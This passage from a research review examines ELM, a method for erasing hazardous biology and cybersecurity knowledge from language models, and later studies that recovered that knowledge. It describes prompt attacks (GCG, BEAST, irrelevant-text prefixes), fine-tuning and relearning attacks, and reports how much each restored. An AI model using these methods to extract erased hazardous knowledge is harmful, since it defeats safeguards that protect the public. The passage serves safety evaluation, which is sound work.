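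Gandikota and colleagues also measured the norm (overall size) of the activations on text about the erased subjects. Both ELM and RMU produced abnormal norms in the early layers. The norms returned to normal by the middle layers with ELM but stayed abnormal in all later layers with RMU. The authors take this to mean that ELM changes the early stage, where the model retrieves facts, and leaves the later stage, where it produces text, mostly intact. They hypothesize that the lasting disruption makes RMU write gibberish, which would explain the R-PPL gap on Zephyr.

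The abnormal early activations are also evidence against ELM's innocence in the strict sense. The erased subject triggers them in the edited layers, so someone with access to the activations could probably work out which subject the developer had targeted. A model never trained on the subject would presumably not show them.

### Attacks and retraining

Gandikota and colleagues then tried to extract the knowledge with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated attack that adds a string of characters to a question and keeps adjusting the string to make a cooperative reply more likely. GCG succeeded on the original models within 200 steps. It hadn't succeeded on the ELM models after more than 5,000, and a faster attack called BEAST also failed. In the printed examples, the attacked ELM models wrote about a Japanese band, an essay-writing service and statistics.

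These failures are good evidence that ordinary users won't find a prompt that restores the knowledge, but weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone. Both attacks change only the prompt, so they can fail if the edit has blocked the model's usual way of retrieving the facts without removing them. Gandikota and colleagues print examples rather than success rates over a large set of questions. In their examples, RMU and RepNoise also produced nothing useful to an attacker, so ELM may be no more resistant than those methods.

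Retraining is a harder test because it changes the weights. When Gandikota and colleagues trained the erased Zephyr model on the original forget set, its biology score rose from 29.7 to 42.2 and its computer-security score from 27.2 to 29.4. The model regained about 36% of the points it had lost in biology and 13% in computer security. The authors conclude that retraining can bring the knowledge back, but less easily than before.

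The forget set is full of information about the subject, so the model may have learned some facts anew from it instead of regaining access to old ones. Training on text that doesn't contain the answers would help to distinguish the two. The authors also don't report how long they trained or at what learning rate, so 42.2 is best read as a minimum for what an attacker could recover.

Gandikota and colleagues ran all of their tests in English, which they list as a limitation. It could be a serious one, because an earlier model that had apparently unlearned Harry Potter still produced facts about the books in Russian. They also warn that a model may retain harmful knowledge that their measures fail to detect, which could give developers a false sense of security, and they say that unlearning should not be the only safeguard. They also worry that someone could use the method to remove legitimate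 knowledge from a model without its users noticing.

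## Later tests and comparisons with other methods

In four studies from 2025, other researchers tested ELM harder than its inventors had. In two of the studies they tried to recover the erased knowledge, and in the other two they compared ELM with new methods of their own.

### Attacks on the weights

The broadest of the four is *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. Zora Che, Stephen Casper and colleagues used eight methods to erase hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then tried to recover it with eleven attacks. Gandikota, one of ELM's inventors, is a co-author.

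Before the attacks, they gave each erased model an unlearning score:

$$S = \frac{(W_{\text{before}} - W_{\text{after}}) - (U_{\text{before}} - U_{\text{after}})}{W_{\text{before}} - 0.25}$$

$W$ is accuracy on the WMDP questions about hazardous biology. $U$ measures general ability, with half the weight on MT-Bench and a quarter each on MMLU and AGIEval, another multiple-choice test. A score of 1 means that the erased model does no better than chance on the biology questions and has lost no general ability. For ELM, $W$ fell from 0.70 to 0.24 and $U$ fell by about 0.033, so the score is (0.46 − 0.033) / 0.45, or 0.95.

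The table shows five of the eight methods. Representation Rerouting trains a model so that its activations on the erased subject are unrelated to the original ones. Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) trains the model against a simulated attacker who fine-tunes it.

| Version | WMDP biology | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | MMLU | MT-Bench | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
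| Original | 70 | 75 | 71 | 64 | 7.8 | 0 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 59 | 7.6 | 0.95 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 59 | 6.8 | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 59 | 7.1 | 0.78 |
| Representation Rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 61 | 7.6 | 0.96 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 54 | 1.2 | 0.09 |

ELM had the second-best score, just behind Representation Rerouting. Its lead over RMU comes mostly from MT-Bench, which covers ordinary conversation and so doesn't test seamlessness. The score also leaves out the attacks, against which ELM did badly. Prompt attacks raised its accuracy by 14 points, more than for any other method.

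Tampering attacks change a model's activations or weights instead of its prompt, and the most effective ones were short fine-tuning runs. The best attack raised ELM's score to 71%, the highest of the eight methods. The original model reached the same score under tampering, so by this measure the attack recovered everything ELM had removed. Only TAR resisted tampering, but its MT-Bench score shows that it had severely damaged the model.

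The fine-tuning was too brief to teach a model this much biology from scratch. Che and colleagues also attacked the erased models by training them on harmless biology papers, and the shortest of these attacks raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. That is hard to explain unless most of the knowledge was still in the weights.

Gandikota and colleagues had found much less recovery in their own retraining test, where ELM's Zephyr model reached only 42.2%. The two studies used different models and ELM settings, which could explain some of the gap. But Che and colleagues had made the heavier edit, which should, if anything, be harder to undo. It is more likely that they tried harder to recover the knowledge, since a weak attack recovers little even if the knowledge is still there. Che and colleagues ran several kinds of fine-tuning and reported the most successful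 attack on each model, whereas Gandikota and colleagues reported a single result.

Che and colleagues also asked whether tampering can help predict how well undiscovered prompt attacks would work. They saved each erased model at several stages of training, producing 65 versions. On 64 of these, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack. They suggest using fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt could extract. For ELM, the gap between 38% and 71% means that a better prompt might extract much more. Their experiments covered only one base model and, for erasure, only biology.

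### Irrelevant text in the prompt

Later that year, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) reported a more effective prompt in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*. They reworded the WMDP biology questions and tested them on the ELM version of Zephyr-7B that Gandikota and colleagues had released. Most of the changes had little effect. ELM's accuracy stayed near 30% when they turned the questions into poems or conversations, and usually when they translated them. ELM's inventors had tested it only in English, and the translation results make that less of a concern, at least for this model.

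Putting irrelevant text in front of the questions worked much better. The most effective kind raised accuracy to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the original model, recovering about three-quarters of the accuracy lost to ELM. (A separate run in the same study gave 55.1%.) The added text contained no biology and the weights were unchanged, so the model must still have had the knowledge after ELM.

Changing only the prompt had thus recovered more from ELM's Zephyr model than Gandikota and colleagues did by retraining it, so the model had clearly kept far more than their test showed.

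Jang and colleagues then trained linear probes on each layer. The probes found nothing useful in RMU's activations, with or without the irrelevant text. Adding the text made the right answers readable from ELM's activations again. The ELM paper's near-chance probe results therefore held only for ordinary questions, and the model still stored the knowledge.

Four other ELM models behaved the same way. Their accuracy was between 29% and 34% on the plain questions, and adding the irrelevant text raised it to between 47% and 59%. One of the four came from Che and colleagues, whose own prompt attacks, including automated searches, had raised accuracy to at most 38%. Jang and colleagues reached 54.7% with the irrelevant text, though the two groups may not have tested exactly the same version, since Jang and colleagues measured 32.5% before the attack and Che and colleagues measured 24%. Even so,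 a failed automated search is weak evidence that no simple prompt will work, and Gandikota and colleagues had relied on such searches for their claim of robustness.

None of the other seven methods showed a comparable recovery. Jang and colleagues conclude that ELM suppresses knowledge while RMU removes it more robustly. The evidence for suppression in ELM is strong, but the conclusion overstates RMU's robustness, since RMU's score rose from 26% to 57% under tampering. RMU's Zephyr model also answered only about 37% of the questions with a valid letter, but 39% of those answers were correct, so some knowledge seems to have survived there as well.

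Nobody has explained why the irrelevant text works. Jang and colleagues suggest that the way the model splits it into tokens may disrupt the suppression, but they didn't test this. They also used only multiple-choice biology questions, so it is still unknown whether irrelevant text would get an ELM model to write a correct and detailed explanation.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

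Retraining on the forget set is an ambiguous test because the text may contain the answers. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger proposed a stricter version in 2024. The tester splits the facts into two groups, chosen so that knowing one helps as little as possible with the other. After erasing both groups, the tester retrains the model on the first and asks about the second. If the model can answer those questions again, it can't have learned the answers from the new training text, so it must have kept them after the erasure.

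Xiao, Xu and colleagues ran this test in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (May 2026), but didn't include ELM. After RMU, Llama-3.1-8B answered 26.7% of the held-out biology questions correctly. Retraining on the other facts raised this to 49.8%, compared with 64.0% for the original model. In computer security, the score rose from 28.7% to 54.6%, close to the original 57.6%.

Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) ran a looser version of the test on ELM in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, which introduced a rival method called PISCES. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal vectors into many features, each ideally standing for one idea. The researchers pick out the features that match the concept and edit them out of the weights directly.

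The researchers erased eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, guns, baseball and uranium, from two small chat models. They then retrained the erased models on text about each concept, after removing passages that contained answers to the test questions. The questions were open-ended and another AI model graded the answers, so guessing would score close to zero, rather than the 25% expected on a four-option multiple-choice test. The figures below are percentages of the original model's score.

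| Model | Method | Erased concept | Similar subjects | MMLU | Erased concept after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b-it | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8b-it | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

Retraining restored all the knowledge that ELM had erased from Llama and most of what it had erased from Gemma. Llama's recovery score of 103.1 has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is indistinguishable from full recovery.

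Filtering out the answers is less strict than splitting the facts into independent groups, because related text can still make a missing answer easier to guess. But the PISCES models had the same hints and recovered much less, so guessing can't account for most of ELM's recovery.

Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation of how training on some facts can bring back others. A model's activations vary mostly along a few main directions, which many texts share. The unlearning methods they examined mostly changed the activations along those directions, and retraining quickly reversed the changes, often by more than 90%. Because the directions are shared, retraining on one set of facts also restores access to the rest.

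When the erasure instead targeted the less prominent directions and was combined with two earlier techniques, retraining raised held-out biology accuracy only from 22.8% to 26.4%, while MMLU fell by less than a point. A finished model can therefore be edited without making the erased knowledge easy to relearn. The same explanation might apply to ELM, but this is a guess because ELM was not one of the methods examined.

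### Damage to related subjects and fluency

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested whether erasing a concept damaged the model's knowledge of similar subjects. For example, when the concept was Harry Potter, they asked about *The Lord of the Rings* and Marvel. ELM and PISCES erased the concepts about equally well on Gemma, but on similar subjects ELM lost 46% of the original model's accuracy and PISCES lost 16%. With ELM, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by only 11%, so most of the harm did not show up there.

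These losses are much larger than the slight ones Gandikota and colleagues describe, though the set-up may not have suited ELM. The forget set for each concept was a single Wikipedia article, far less text than Gandikota and colleagues used. ELM may also do better on a large model, as it did here on Llama, which kept 71% of its accuracy on similar subjects.

*CRISP*, by Tomer Ashuach, Dana Arad and colleagues, includes a more direct test of seamlessness. CRISP is another method based on sparse autoencoders, and it fine-tunes the model so that features typical of the forget set become inactive. The researchers gave each erased model 100 prompts on topics in or near the erased subject, such as infection and genetics, and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the fluency of the text from 0 to 2. This avoids the main weakness of reverse perplexity. In the results for Llama-3.1-8B below, "related subjects"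 are harmless biology or computer science questions from MMLU.

| Erased subject | Version | WMDP | Related subjects | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Original | 68.3 | 76.8 | 61.2 | 1.24 |
| | ELM | 41.4 | 62.2 | 55.3 | 0.25 |
| | RMU | 34.5 | 67.8 | 59.5 | 0.56 |
| | CRISP | 30.9 | 74.1 | 60.3 | 0.77 |
| Computer security | Original | 41.0 | 54.0 | 61.2 | 1.27 |
| | ELM | 30.8 | 53.0 | 58.6 | 0.99 |
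| | RMU | 33.7 | 55.0 | 61.2 | 0.68 |
| | CRISP | 29.4 | 53.0 | 58.9 | 1.14 |

ELM left the model more fluent than RMU did after erasing computer security, but less fluent after erasing biology. The pattern was the same on Gemma-2-2B, the second model in the study, where ELM scored only 0.14 in biology and RMU scored 0.76. ELM's advantage in fluency, already doubtful on some models in the original paper, therefore seems to depend on the subject being erased.

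The printed samples are poor too. Given a harmless opening about how viruses replicate, the ELM version of Llama continued with "blah blah blah. I'm not going to talk about that" and then left a placeholder where a new topic should have gone. This looks like a remnant of ELM's training, which uses a stock reply about changing the subject. RMU's continuation of the same sentence was gibberish.

Ashuach and colleagues tried 200 settings for each method and chose the best ones by erasure and by performance on related subjects and MMLU, but not by fluency. A different ELM setting might have produced more fluent text. They also left tests of resistance to attacks for future work, so CRISP's lower WMDP scores could turn out to be as easy to reverse as ELM's.

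### How well the researchers tuned the competing methods

The new results also cast doubt on one of the original comparisons. In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, RMU did much worse than ELM on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scoring 46.2% on WMDP biology and 56.5% on MMLU. When Che and colleagues applied RMU to the same model, it erased far more and did less damage, scoring 26% on WMDP biology and 59% on MMLU.

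The settings probably explain this. Che and colleagues used the learning rate that Gandikota and colleagues seem to have skipped, and a scale about three times as large for RMU's random direction. Gandikota and colleagues also reused their settings from the plain version of Llama3-8B without a new search, so the 46.2% is a poor guide to what RMU can do.

With better tuning, RMU and ELM score nearly the same on this model in both erasure and MMLU. ELM is better at conversation, scoring 7.6 on MT-Bench to RMU's 6.8, while RMU does better on AGIEval. ELM's large lead over RMU on Llama models hasn't held up. On Llama-3.1-8B, RMU erased more than ELM in the PISCES comparison and in CRISP's biology test, but less in CRISP's computer-security test.

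Researchers with rival methods may have understated ELM's performance in the same way. *CRISP* reports that ELM reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on biology questions only to 41.4% and lowered its MMLU score by 5.8 points. Gandikota and colleagues had reduced biology accuracy to 33.3% on the closely related Llama3-8B, with a 4.9-point drop on MMLU. The models and question sets differ a little, but ELM did worse on both measures in *CRISP*, which suggests that 200 attempts at tuning it still missed its best settings.

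Both rival teams tried the same number of settings for every method, which is fairer than tuning only their own. But they knew their own methods best and chose which ranges to search and which measures to report, so their rankings may favor those methods. This concern applies less to the evidence that attackers can undo ELM, because a team that included Gandikota, who helped develop ELM, also found that the erased knowledge could be fully recovered.
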